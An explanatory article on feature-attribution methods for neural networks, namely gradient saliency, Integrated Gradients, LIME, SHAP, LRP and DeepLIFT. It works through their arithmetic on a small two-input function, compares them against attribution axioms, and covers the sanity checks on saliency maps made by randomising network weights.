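# Feature-attribution scores and what they cannot show about how neural networks combine features

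## What is a feature-attribution score, and what does it mean for a network to combine features?

Feature attribution is a family of methods for explaining the outputs of machine-learning models, especially neural networks. Given an input such as a photograph or a film review, a feature-attribution method assigns each pixel or word a score that estimates how much it contributed to the output. The best-known methods are gradient saliency maps, LIME and SHAP. Developers use the scores to debug models and to give users a reason for a prediction. But neural networks usually combine the parts of an input, and one score per part may not show how they do so.

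### Layers, input features and internal features

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. A unit, or neuron, multiplies each number from the layer below by a weight, adds up the products and passes the total through a nonlinear function. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) reported that the most popular such function when they wrote was the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. A training procedure adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs come close to the desired ones.

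Without the nonlinear function, a stack of weighted sums would amount to a single weighted sum, in which each input adds its own share regardless of the others. The nonlinear function allows a unit to respond to two inputs together but to neither alone. For example, suppose a unit adds two inputs, each either 0 or 1, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU. Its output is 1 if both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise.

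The word "feature" has two meanings in this field, which causes confusion. An input feature is one part of what the network receives, such as a pixel, a word, or a column in a table of patient records. An internal feature is something the network detects in its hidden layers. In the textbook description for images, from LeCun and colleagues, units in the first layer typically respond to edges at particular places and angles, units in the next layer to arrangements of edges, and later units to parts of familiar objects and then to whole objects. The network learns these detectors during training, without an engineer designing them.

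Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, looked for internal features in InceptionV1, an image classifier, by studying individual neurons and the weights between them. They found curve detectors in the early layers and detectors for wheels or floppy ears in later ones. The evidence for the curve detectors is fairly strong, because the researchers set the weights by hand, following their own account of how the detection works, and got units that behaved much like the originals. Other neurons didn't match a single feature. One responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, which have no property in common. Partly for that reason, Olah and colleagues treat an internal feature as a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer, with the single neuron as the simplest case. They called their general claims speculative and reported that researchers disagreed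 about whether such meaningful features exist at all.

### One prediction, one number per input feature

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) formally defines an attribution. Let F be the function that the network computes, with an output between 0 and 1, and let x = (x₁, …, xₙ) be an input with n features. An attribution of F(x), relative to a baseline input x′, is a list (a₁, …, aₙ) in which aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to F(x). The definition does not specify what "contribution" means, and attribution methods differ mainly in how they define it.

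The baseline represents the absence of the input's features. When people blame an outcome on a cause, they implicitly compare it with what would have happened without that cause, and an attribution method needs a similar comparison. The baseline might be an all-black image for a photograph, or zeros in place of the numbers that encode each word for text.

Explanations of this kind are local, meaning that each concerns one input and one output. A photograph of 100 by 100 pixels gets 10,000 scores, which researchers usually draw over the image as a heatmap called a saliency map. The map depends on both the photograph and the class being explained. Many methods give both positive and negative scores. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, gives the example of a model that predicts flu. Sneezing and headache get positive weights, while the absence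 of fatigue gets a negative weight because it is evidence against the diagnosis.

People want several things from such a list. A doctor can check the flu explanation against medical knowledge before acting on the prediction. A developer can decide whether to trust the model in general, or which of two models to deploy. Ribeiro and colleagues also mention a case in which patients' ID numbers correlated strongly with the diagnosis in the training and test data. A model that exploits the ID numbers will look accurate until someone deploys it, and a high score on the ID column would reveal the problem. Sundararajan and colleagues also hope to extract rules from a network for use elsewhere. Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), hope to better understand the process that the model describes.

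To catch the leaked ID number, a developer only has to learn that one column matters. Learning a rule is harder because rules usually join conditions, such as one symptom together with another, or one word unless another precedes it. Someone who wants the rule needs to know how the inputs combine, and they can combine in two senses.

### Interaction: "not good"

Suppose a model scores film reviews, with positive numbers for praise and negative numbers for complaint, and one review contains the phrase "not good". To study the phrase, a researcher runs the model with both words present, with each word alone, and with neither. This requires a value function, v(S), which defines the model's output when only the input features in the set S are present. The four runs give these scores, which are invented for illustration.

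| Words present | Score v |
|---|---|
| neither | 0 |
| "good" | +0.6 |
| "not" | −0.1 |
| "not" and "good" | −0.5 |

If each word simply added its own effect, the full phrase would score +0.6 − 0.1 = +0.5. It scores −0.5. The gap of −1.0 is the interaction of the two words, and the general formula for it is a double difference:

v(1,2) − v(1) − v(2) + v(none)

We can also read the formula as a comparison of two effects. Adding "good" to a review without "not" raises the score by 0.6, while adding it to a review with "not" lowers the score by 0.4. The interaction is the second effect minus the first, or −1.0. When the double difference is zero, each word has the same effect whether or not the other is there, so the two do not interact.

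Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019) build their method on this quantity in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*. They argue that negation should appear as an interaction between the negating word and the word it modifies, and that a network with no detectable interaction of this kind needs fixing. They searched a hundred film reviews for word pairs with large interactions in a convolutional network, making a word "absent" by setting its numerical code to zero. In the sentence "Aficionados of the whodunit won't be disappointed", the interaction they report for the negation is 0.778 of the total change in the model's output. In a review that opens "A crisp psychological drama", the word "A" has almost no effect alone but interacts strongly with "crisp" (0.48), which the researchers attribute to "crisp" counting for more at the start of a review. These examples show that a word with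 almost no effect by itself can change the effect of its neighbour. The researchers chose them because they were interesting, so they don't show how common large interactions are.

Interactions depend on the model, so two networks can combine the same words differently. In *Explaining Explanations*, Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) compared two networks on the sentence "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT, a pre-trained transformer language model, classed it as positive with 98.2% confidence. A smaller convolutional network, trained from scratch, classed it as negative with 97.6% confidence. The researchers measured a positive interaction between "not" and "bad" in DistilBERT, even though "bad" is a negative word. In the smaller network they found mostly negative interactions, such as the one between "movie" and "bad". This is only one example, but the interactions suggest why DistilBERT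 classed the sentence correctly and the smaller network did not.

The double difference depends on the rest of the input. "Not" and "good" may interact in one review and hardly at all in another where other words determine the output. In a twenty-word review, each of the other eighteen words can be present or absent, so any pair has 2¹⁸ (about 262,000) possible backgrounds, and a single number for the pair has to average over them or pick one. The double difference also covers only pairs, while effects can depend on three or more inputs at once.

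### Composition: a car from wheels and windows

Interaction is a property of a model's inputs and outputs, so anyone who can run the model with words removed can measure it without looking inside. Composition is the process by which the network builds later internal features from earlier ones, step by step, as it computes the output.

Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in one of InceptionV1's middle-to-late layers that detects cars. Through its weights, it combines wheel and window features from earlier layers, and it responds when wheels appear in the lower part of the image region it covers and windows in the upper part. The next layer, however, has no dedicated car detector. The car feature is instead spread over several neurons that seem mainly to detect other things, particularly dogs. Olah and colleagues believe that this saves neurons and causes few problems as long as cars and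 dogs seldom appear together.

A network can compose features without any interaction between them. For example, a network that adds up the brightness of each row of an image, then adds the row totals, builds its result in steps, but each pixel contributes its own brightness regardless of the others. The same interaction can also arise from different kinds of composition. One network might give "not good" its low score through an internal feature for negated praise in general, which would also respond to "hardly brilliant". Another might have a detector for "not good" alone. Both could produce exactly the four scores in the table above, but they would respond differently to a review containing "hardly brilliant".

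Suppose a saliency map for a photograph of a car is bright over the wheels and the windows. One question is whether the map shows that the wheels and windows act jointly, so that either would count for less without the other. Another is whether it shows the steps by which the network combines them, for example through a wheel detector, a window detector and a car detector. A method might answer one of these questions and fail on the other, so the evidence on each needs separate treatment.

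Some of the people who built the scoring methods were among the first to point out their limits. Sundararajan, who co-invented the widely used integrated gradients method, also worked with Dhamdhere and others on the paper about word pairs. They call attributions useful but add that "they don't reveal the logic of the network beyond base feature importance". Lee, who helped create SHAP, co-wrote *Explaining Explanations*, which begins by objecting that attributions do not explain why certain input features are important or how they interact.

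### From explaining outputs to studying internals

The modern history starts in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet beat its competitors in a large image-recognition contest. Nobody could tell why it classified images as it did. Bau (2024), in *Salience Maps*, attributes this to the long, hard-to-follow computation and to the inputs being pixels, which mean little individually. Two lines of research followed in response, one on how sensitive outputs are to inputs and one on what individual neurons mean. Zeiler and Fergus worked on both. In their simplest experiment, they slid a small grey square across a photograph and recorded how far the score for the correct class fell at each position. For a picture of a Pomeranian, the score depended mostly on the dog's face.

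Covering every position takes hundreds of runs of the network. In December 2013, *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) showed how to rank all the pixels of an image by their influence on a class score in a single backward pass, and called the result a saliency map. The paper noted that Baehrens and colleagues had used a similar technique in 2010. The maps contained information about where objects were. With their help, a network trained only on image labels located objects in a 2013 contest with an error rate of 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which had been able to learn from marked locations.

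Davies and Khakzar (2024) trace the later history in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*. Researchers began studying inputs and neurons at about the same time, but attribution became more popular because most of deep learning then consisted of classifiers trained on labelled examples, and the natural question about a classifier is why it gave an image a particular label. The attribution methods LIME (2016), integrated gradients (2017) and SHAP (2017) followed, and for some years "interpretation" mostly meant attribution. Researchers then developed foundation models, which are large networks, such as language models, that learn from huge amounts of unlabelled data and serve many purposes. With these models, researchers increasingly asked what the network had learned and what procedures it carried out internally, which is now called mechanistic interpretability.

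Davies and Khakzar liken the change to the one in psychology around 1960, when behaviourism, which explained people by stimulus and response, gave way to the study of mental representations. The comparison is helpful but a little too neat, because by their own account some attribution methods use the activations of internal neurons to score the input. They also don't think the newer work makes the older work obsolete, because people in a hospital still need to know why a model produced a particular output for a patient.

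The study of internals has since grown quickly. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that by mid-2024 researchers could extract internal features automatically from models with billions of weights. Their survey covers SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and saliency maps only briefly, because these methods identify which inputs matter but not the computations that link inputs to outputs. They still consider the methods useful, since a score can point to an input worth removing in a follow-up experiment. Researchers who study internals disagree about how complete an understanding they need. Some want tools for monitoring and steering models now, without a full account of how the models work, while others think only a full causal understanding is enough.

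## How do gradient methods, LIME and SHAP compute their scores?

Attribution methods mostly compute their scores in one of two ways. Gradient methods use calculus to find how the output responds to small changes in each input feature. Perturbation methods, such as LIME and SHAP, run the model on altered copies of the input and compare the outputs. A function of two inputs is enough to follow the arithmetic of nearly all of them:

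f(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ + 2x₁x₂

We want to explain why f rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 5 at (1, 1). Setting only x₁ to 1 gives f(1, 0) = 3, and setting only x₂ to 1 gives f(0, 1) = 0. The double difference is 5 − 3 − 0 + 0 = 2, so the inputs interact, and the interaction comes entirely from the product term 2x₁x₂.

### The gradient and its variants

The gradient of a function is the list of its partial derivatives. Each partial derivative is the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Software computes the gradient by backpropagation, which starts at the output and works back through the layers, multiplying and adding the rates of change. Training uses the same procedure to adjust the weights.

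Simonyan and colleagues justified the plain gradient by starting from a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. In such a model, the size of a weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near a given image, and the weights of that function are the partial derivatives at the image. The researchers scored each pixel by the absolute value of its derivative. A colour pixel consists of three numbers, so they used the largest of the three absolute derivatives. They interpreted a high score to mean that a very small change to the pixel would affect the class score a lot.

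For the example, the derivatives are 3 + 2x₂ and 2x₁, so the gradient at (1, 1) is (5, 2). These are the correct rates of change, but they add up to 7, while the output rises by only 5 between the baseline and the input. The sum is too large because each derivative holds the other input at 1 and so counts the product term in full.

Many researchers multiply each derivative by the value of its input, xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ, and call the method gradient × input. In a linear model, this product is exactly what the input adds to the output. The example again gets (5, 2), because both inputs equal 1. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) points out a drawback for images. If black has the value 0, the pixels of a black ball on a white background always score 0, however much the classifier relies on them. The multiplication also makes maps look sharper, but some of the sharpness may come from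 edges in the photograph.

Users of gradient methods also choose whether to keep the sign of each score. Smilkov and colleagues got clearer pictures from absolute values for photographs, perhaps because the sign depends on context. For example, a ball gives negative gradients if it is dark on a bright background and positive ones if it is white on a dark background. The sign is informative for handwritten digits, which are always white in their dataset. They also capped scores at the 99th percentile, since a few extreme pixels can otherwise leave the rest of the map almost black.

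These maps tend to be noisy, with bright pixels scattered over the image. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the derivatives themselves fluctuate. They changed a photograph by an amount too small for a person to see and tracked the derivatives for one pixel along the way. The network classified every intermediate image correctly, yet the derivatives changed considerably. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over n noisy copies of the input:

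SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × Σₖ ∇f(x + εₖ)

Here ∇f is the gradient and each εₖ is noise drawn from a normal distribution. Noise of 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well, and using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. The researchers judged the results by eye because there is no correct map to compare them with. In the example, the noise cancels out on average and the scores stay at (5, 2).

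*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, explains that the average is the exact gradient of a slightly smoothed version of the model. Some versions of the method average absolute values instead, and the result is then no longer the gradient of any smoothed model.

Gradients can also miss a feature's effect because of saturation, where the output has stopped changing with the input. Averaging over nearby inputs may not fix this. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of the one-input network 1 − ReLU(1 − x), whose output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so x gets a score of 0 even though it accounts for the output's entire change from the baseline at x = 0. A classifier's output can be flat in the same way when its predicted probability is already close to 1.

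### Integrated Gradients

To deal with saturation, Sundararajan and colleagues collect gradients all the way from the baseline to the input. For a photograph with a black baseline, this means a series of images that brighten gradually from black to the original. The score of input feature i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The integral is the average of the derivative along the straight line from x′ to x, and the factor in front is the change in the input feature along that line. For the saturated network, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average is ½ and the change is 2, so x gets a score of 1.

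In the example, the line consists of the points (α, α). The derivatives there are 3 + 2α and 2α, which average 4 and 1, so Integrated Gradients gives (4, 1). The scores add up to 5, the full change in the output. They always add up to the full change, because each small step along the line changes the output by the sum of the inputs' contributions, and each input's score is the total of its contributions over all the steps.

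Software approximates the integral by summing over a number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, although a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend checking that the scores add up to the difference in outputs and using more steps if they don't.

The user also has to choose the baseline. If it is (1, 0) instead of (0, 0), only x₂ changes on the way to (1, 1), and the scores become (0, 2). Sarpong and Commey make the same point with the product of two inputs and argue that both answers are valid because they explain different comparisons. For classifiers, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a class score near zero and contains no signal, such as a black image. A near-zero class score is not enough, because someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope so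 that its "elephant" score is zero, and attribution scores computed from that baseline would partly reflect the microscope. The all-zero baseline for text matches no real text, but it works because training tends to give unimportant words codes close to zero.

The straight line is also a choice. Every path gives the same total, but the division between the inputs depends on the path. If x₁ rises to 1 before x₂ moves, x₁ gets 3 and x₂ gets 2. If x₂ rises first, x₁ gets 5 and x₂ gets 0. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight line because it is the simplest path and treats the inputs alike.

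### Methods that alter the backward pass or use hidden layers

Four other well-known methods use the network's layers, so the formula for f does not determine their scores. Applying them requires a specific network, such as 3x₁ + 2 × ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). Its hidden unit outputs 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 at the other three corners, so the network agrees with f at all four. Like f, it has a gradient of (5, 2) at (1, 1) and Integrated Gradients scores of (4, 1).

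*Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced Guided Backpropagation to visualise what a network built only from convolutional layers had learned. Ordinary backpropagation stops the signal at a ReLU that was off when the network processed the input. Guided Backpropagation also stops any signal that is negative when it arrives at a ReLU. In the example network, every signal is positive, so the scores are (5, 2), the same as for the gradient. But the method can miss an input that lowers the output. Sundararajan and colleagues show that x₂ always gets a score of 0 in the network ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)), even where raising x₂ reduces the output.

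*Grad-CAM* (2016) traces the gradient of the class score back only as far as the last convolutional layer. Each channel k of that layer is a grid Aₖ showing how strongly one detector responds at each position in the image. The method averages the gradient over the grid to get a weight αₖ for the channel, and computes the map ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ). The map is as coarse as the grid, and software enlarges it to fit the image. Grad-CAM doesn't apply to the example, which has no grid. Bau notes that the averaging step works well in practice but has no simple theoretical justification.

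Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues proposed in 2015, starts with the output value and passes it back through the network as "relevance". In the basic rule, each unit divides its relevance among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each one added to its total. The hidden unit in the example contributes 2 to the output and splits this equally between the inputs, which gives (4, 1). If the constant −1 inside the unit also gets a share, the inputs get (5, 2) and the constant gets −2. These input scores match gradient × input. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) report in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* that the original LRP rules are equivalent to gradient × input up to scaling. Other rules split the relevance differently, for example to avoid dividing by numbers close to zero.

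Shrikumar and colleagues developed DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input. Its Rescale rule replaces the derivative with the change in a neuron's output divided by the change in its total. In the example, the hidden unit's total goes from −1 to 1 while its output goes from 0 to 1, so the ratio is ½ and the scores are (4, 1). Shrikumar and colleagues show that the Rescale rule can mislead. When a network outputs the smaller of two inputs, the rule gives all the credit to the smaller input, although both matter. Their second rule, RevealCancel, avoids this by handling positive and negative contributions separately.

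### LIME: a linear fit to masked copies

LIME needs no access to the network's layers or gradients, so it works on any model that returns an output. Ribeiro and colleagues first divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, using words for text and superpixels (patches of similar neighbouring pixels) for images. A list of ones and zeros, z′, describes an altered copy of the input, with 1 for each part that stays and 0 for each part that LIME removes or greys out.

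LIME makes many such copies by randomly choosing how many parts to keep and then which ones. It runs the model on every copy and gives each copy z a weight according to its distance D from the original x:

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Copies that resemble the original count for more, and the width σ controls how quickly the weight falls off. Finally, LIME fits a linear surrogate model g by choosing the coefficients that minimise the weighted squared error:

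Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

The coefficients of g are the scores. To keep the explanation short, Ribeiro and colleagues score only K parts. They choose the parts with Lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero, and then refit the coefficients of those parts. In 2016, computing an explanation from 5,000 copies took under three seconds on a laptop for a model of 1,000 decision trees, while explaining one prediction of the Inception image network took about ten minutes.

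The example has only four possible copies, at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), with outputs 0, 3, 0 and 5. If all four have the same weight, the best linear fit is

g = −0.5 + 4x₁ + x₂

The scores are (4, 1) again, but the fit has an intercept of −0.5 and misses every corner by 0.5. At the input itself, it gives 4.5 instead of 5. No linear function can pass through all four points, because a linear function has no interaction term.

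The weights affect the scores. If the original has weight 1, the copies with one part missing have weight ½, and the empty copy has weight ¼, the scores become about (4.33, 1.33), with an intercept of −0.89. As σ shrinks further, the scores approach (5, 2), the amounts by which the output falls when the user removes x₁ alone or x₂ alone from the full input. A LIME score therefore depends on how large a neighbourhood the user considers, and the original method sets the weights by rule of thumb.

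Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two further limits. First, the parts LIME removes may not be suited to explaining the model's behaviour. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", for example, removing patches cannot explain why. Second, if the model is strongly nonlinear even close to the input, no linear surrogate will be faithful. LIME can at least measure how well the surrogate fits the copies, so users know when to distrust it.

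### SHAP: averaging over every order

SHAP adapts a method from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley considered how to divide the payoff of a joint project among its participants when each participant's contribution depends on who else takes part. Lundberg and Lee treat the input features as the participants and the value function v(S) as the payoff of a group S.

One can imagine adding the input features one at a time and crediting each with the change in v when it arrives. The credit depends on the order, so the Shapley value averages over all orders. With n input features, the score of feature i is

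φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all groups S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in the group. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i in a random order.

For the example, let v(S) be the output when the inputs in S equal 1 and the others equal 0. Setting x₁ to 1 first adds 3 to the output, and then setting x₂ to 1 adds 2. In the other order, x₂ adds nothing and x₁ adds 5. Averaged over the two orders, x₁ adds 4 and x₂ adds 1.

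The exact calculation is difficult because the number of groups doubles with each additional input feature. Sarpong and Commey consider it generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. One alternative is to average the credits over a random sample of feature orders. The resulting estimate is correct on average and becomes more precise as the sample grows.

Lundberg and Lee's own method, KernelSHAP, builds on LIME. Their starting point was that LIME, DeepLIFT, LRP and several earlier methods all produce an explanation of the same form, a constant plus one number for each feature that is present. They asked which explanation of this form has three properties. It should match the model's output at the input, give nothing to missing features, and never lower a feature's score when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every context. For a given value function,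 only the Shapley values qualify. LIME's weights do not generally produce them, so Lundberg and Lee derived weights that do:

π(z′) = (n − 1) / [C(n, |z′|) × |z′| × (n − |z′|)]

Here |z′| is the number of features present in the copy, and C(n, |z′|) is the number of copies of that size. With ten features, a copy with one or nine present has a weight of 0.1, while a copy with five present has a weight of about 0.0014. LIME gives the most weight to nearly complete copies, whereas KernelSHAP weights nearly empty copies just as heavily as nearly complete ones. The formula gives the empty and full copies infinite weight, which in practice forces the fit to pass through those two points exactly.

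In the example, the intercept must therefore be 0 and the scores must add up to 5. The other two corners have equal weight, and the best fit to them under these conditions is (4, 1). With many features, KernelSHAP runs the model on only a sample of the copies, so its scores are estimates. For models made of decision trees, a separate algorithm, TreeSHAP, uses the structure of the trees to compute exact Shapley values in a reasonable time.

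### What it means for an input feature to be absent

The Shapley formula requires v(S) for every group, but most models cannot run with some of their inputs missing. The example replaces an absent input with a fixed baseline of 0. SHAP usually replaces absent inputs with values from a dataset instead and averages the model's output over them. Researchers do this in two ways, which can give considerably different scores.

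An interventional value function draws the absent features from the data without regard to the features that are present. A conditional value function draws them only from cases consistent with the present features:

- Interventional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_absent)]
- Conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

E denotes an average over the data, X is a random example from the data, and x_S stands for the actual values of the features in S. The two definitions agree if the features are independent of one another, but usually differ otherwise.

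For example, suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data, and half of the cases are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1). The average output of f is then 2.5, which replaces the baseline output.

| Inputs present | Interventional v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| x₁ = 1 | 4 | 5 |
| x₂ = 1 | 2.5 | 5 |
| both | 5 | 5 |

With x₁ present, the interventional function sets x₂ to 0 half of the time and gives an average of 4. The conditional function keeps x₂ at 1, because x₂ is always 1 when x₁ is, and gives 5. For the same model and input, the Shapley values are therefore (2, 0.5) with the interventional function and (1.25, 1.25) with the conditional one.

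Each definition has a drawback. The interventional one requires running the model on inputs such as (1, 0), which never occur in the data and may produce odd outputs. The conditional one can give a nonzero score to an input that the model does not use. If the model were 3x₁, the conditional scores would be (0.75, 0.75), because x₁ can be inferred from x₂, while the interventional scores would be (1.5, 0).

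Sarpong and Commey report that researchers still disagree about which version to use. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional version for almost all purposes and argue that the conditional one confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional version for risk management, because the interventional one evaluates the model on unrealistic cases. The 3x₁ case favours the interventional version for finding out which inputs a model uses. The conditional version is better for measuring how much an input reveals about the prediction.

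Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with the conditional version. To make the calculation practical, they suggest assuming that the features are independent, which turns it into the interventional version. KernelSHAP software normally computes the interventional version, so a published "SHAP value" may not match the original definition. Sarpong and Commey ask researchers to state which version they computed.

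### Axioms, and which methods satisfy them

Researchers have no correct scores to compare against, so many judge methods by axioms, which are properties they think any reasonable method should have. Five axioms come up repeatedly.

- Completeness: the scores add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline.
- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.
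- Symmetry: if swapping two inputs never changes the output, and they have equal values in both the input and the baseline, they get equal scores.
- Dummy: an input that never affects the output gets a score of zero.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every possible input get the same scores.

Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrate a failure of implementation invariance with two small networks:

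Network A: ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

Network B: ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The networks subtract 1 at different stages but always have the same output. At (3, 1), with (0, 0) as the baseline, both output 1. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives (1.5, −0.5) for network A and (2, −1) for network B. Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both, because gradients depend only on the function a network computes.

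The same pair of networks also shows that DeepLIFT can violate the dummy axiom. A network that computes A minus B always outputs 0, so neither input affects it. But DeepLIFT gives the inputs scores of (−0.5, 0.5), the difference between its scores for A and B. Any method that satisfies linearity and dummy must also satisfy implementation invariance.

The table lists each method's scores for the example and the axioms the method satisfies. It leaves out Grad-CAM, which scores positions in a hidden layer. The scores for Guided Backpropagation, LRP and DeepLIFT are for the ReLU network above. LRP uses its basic rule, and DeepLIFT uses its Rescale rule. The LIME row is for a fit to all possible copies with no limit on the number of scores, and the gradient rows are for scores that keep their signs.

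| Method | Scores at (1, 1) | Completeness | Linearity | Symmetry | Dummy | Implementation invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (5, 2) | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Gradient × input | (5, 2) | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| SmoothGrad | (5, 2) on average | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Integrated Gradients | (4, 1) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Guided Backpropagation | (5, 2) | no | no | no | no | no |
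| LRP | (4, 1) | yes, if the output at the baseline is 0 | yes | no | no | no |
| DeepLIFT | (4, 1) | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| LIME | (4, 1) with equal weights | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Shapley value with a fixed baseline | (4, 1) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

"No" means that the method can violate the axiom in some cases. In a larger table, Sarpong and Commey credit DeepLIFT with dummy and, under some conditions, implementation invariance. The counterexample above needs only a few ReLUs, so the stricter answer seems right for neural networks in general. Sarpong and Commey also do not credit the gradient with symmetry. But if swapping two inputs never changes a function's output, its derivatives with respect to those inputs are equal wherever the inputs are equal and the gradient exists.

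Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value satisfy all five axioms but disagree on some functions. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs the smaller of x₁ and x₂, with input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0). Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, x₁ is always the smaller, so Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output to x₁ and the scores are (1, 0). The Shapley value is (½, ½), because raising either input alone leaves the output at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these results "somewhat subjective".

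Supporters of each method have looked for axioms that only it satisfies. For a fixed value function, only the Shapley value satisfies completeness, linearity, symmetry and dummy. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that Integrated Gradients is the only single-path method that satisfies their axioms, but other researchers found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) later gave four sets of axioms, each of which only Integrated Gradients satisfies within a class of methods. One set combines linearity, completeness and dummy with a condition called symmetric monotonicity. All these proofs assume their axioms, and a user who doesn't need the scores to add up has little reason to accept completeness.

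### Where the product term goes

The proof that the Shapley value is unique also explains the scores of (4, 1). Any value function that is zero for the empty group is a sum of pieces, one for each group of inputs, and each piece adds a fixed amount only when its whole group is present. The example has two such pieces. One adds 3 when x₁ is present, and the other adds 2 when both inputs are present.

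By the dummy axiom, x₁ gets all of the piece worth 3. The inputs play identical roles in the piece worth 2, so symmetry requires their scores to be equal. Completeness requires those scores to add up to 2, so each input gets 1. By linearity, the scores for the two pieces add up, so x₁ gets 3 + 1 = 4 and x₂ gets 1.

The equal split therefore comes from the axioms, not from anything the method found in the model. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) uses a narrower form of linearity that applies only to models without interactions, where each input has its own function and the model adds up the results. In such a model, each input's score must equal the score its own function would get. Together with completeness, this condition fixes the scores for a model such as 3x₁, but by itself it places no constraint on how to divide 2x₁x₂.

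The methods that agree on the example divide the credit differently when the terms are more complicated. For x₁²x₂ at (1, 1), with the same baseline, Integrated Gradients gives (⅔, ⅓) and the Shapley value gives (½, ½). For the product of three inputs that all equal 1, each input gets a Shapley value of ⅓, while a linear fit with equal weights on the eight corners gives each ¼. All of these methods have to turn a joint effect into separate numbers, so the score of 4 in the example doesn't show that 3 came from x₁ alone and 1 from a term that needs both inputs.

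## How far do the scores depend on the network, and how far on the method?

An explanation of a network should change when the network changes. If a method draws nearly the same saliency map for a trained network and for one with random weights, the map contains little information about what the network learned. Researchers have tested for this by randomising networks. They have also made changes that don't affect the predictions, where a user might expect the scores to stay the same, and compared the scores that different methods and models give for the same input.

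### Randomising the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues ran two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and compared the maps from before and after. They started with the layer closest to the output and worked back towards the input until nothing the network had learned was left. In a variant, they randomised one layer at a time and kept the others. Their largest network was Inception v3, a photograph classifier, which they randomised in 17 blocks. The others were small networks for classifying handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

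One measure of similarity was rank correlation, which is 1 when two maps rank the pixels in the same order and about 0 when the rankings are unrelated. Other measures, including SSIM, which compares two maps patch by patch, were of visual similarity.

The gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation maps hardly changed, however many layers the researchers randomised. The same was true of Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the Guided Backpropagation map. A bug in the original code somewhat exaggerated this result. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) confirmed that the bug kept these maps identical even when the randomisation reached the early layers. But in that paper's own runs, randomising the last layer still left the Guided Backpropagation map unchanged, and a method that ignores the last layer cannot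 faithfully explain the prediction.

Integrated Gradients and gradient × input had mixed results. In the map for one photograph, a bird's outline remained visible after the researchers randomized several of the network's blocks. The rank correlation with the original map stayed high for absolute values but fell to zero almost immediately for signed values. With a black baseline, both methods give black pixels a score of 0, so a white digit on a black background produces a digit-shaped map even if the gradient is random.

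For the second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained new networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised the training images, reaching over 95% accuracy on them, but did no better than chance on new ones. Maps from the gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation maps changed visibly but still gave positive scores to most of the digit. In maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient × input, many scores changed sign, but the shape of the digit stayed clear. The researchers warned that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation.

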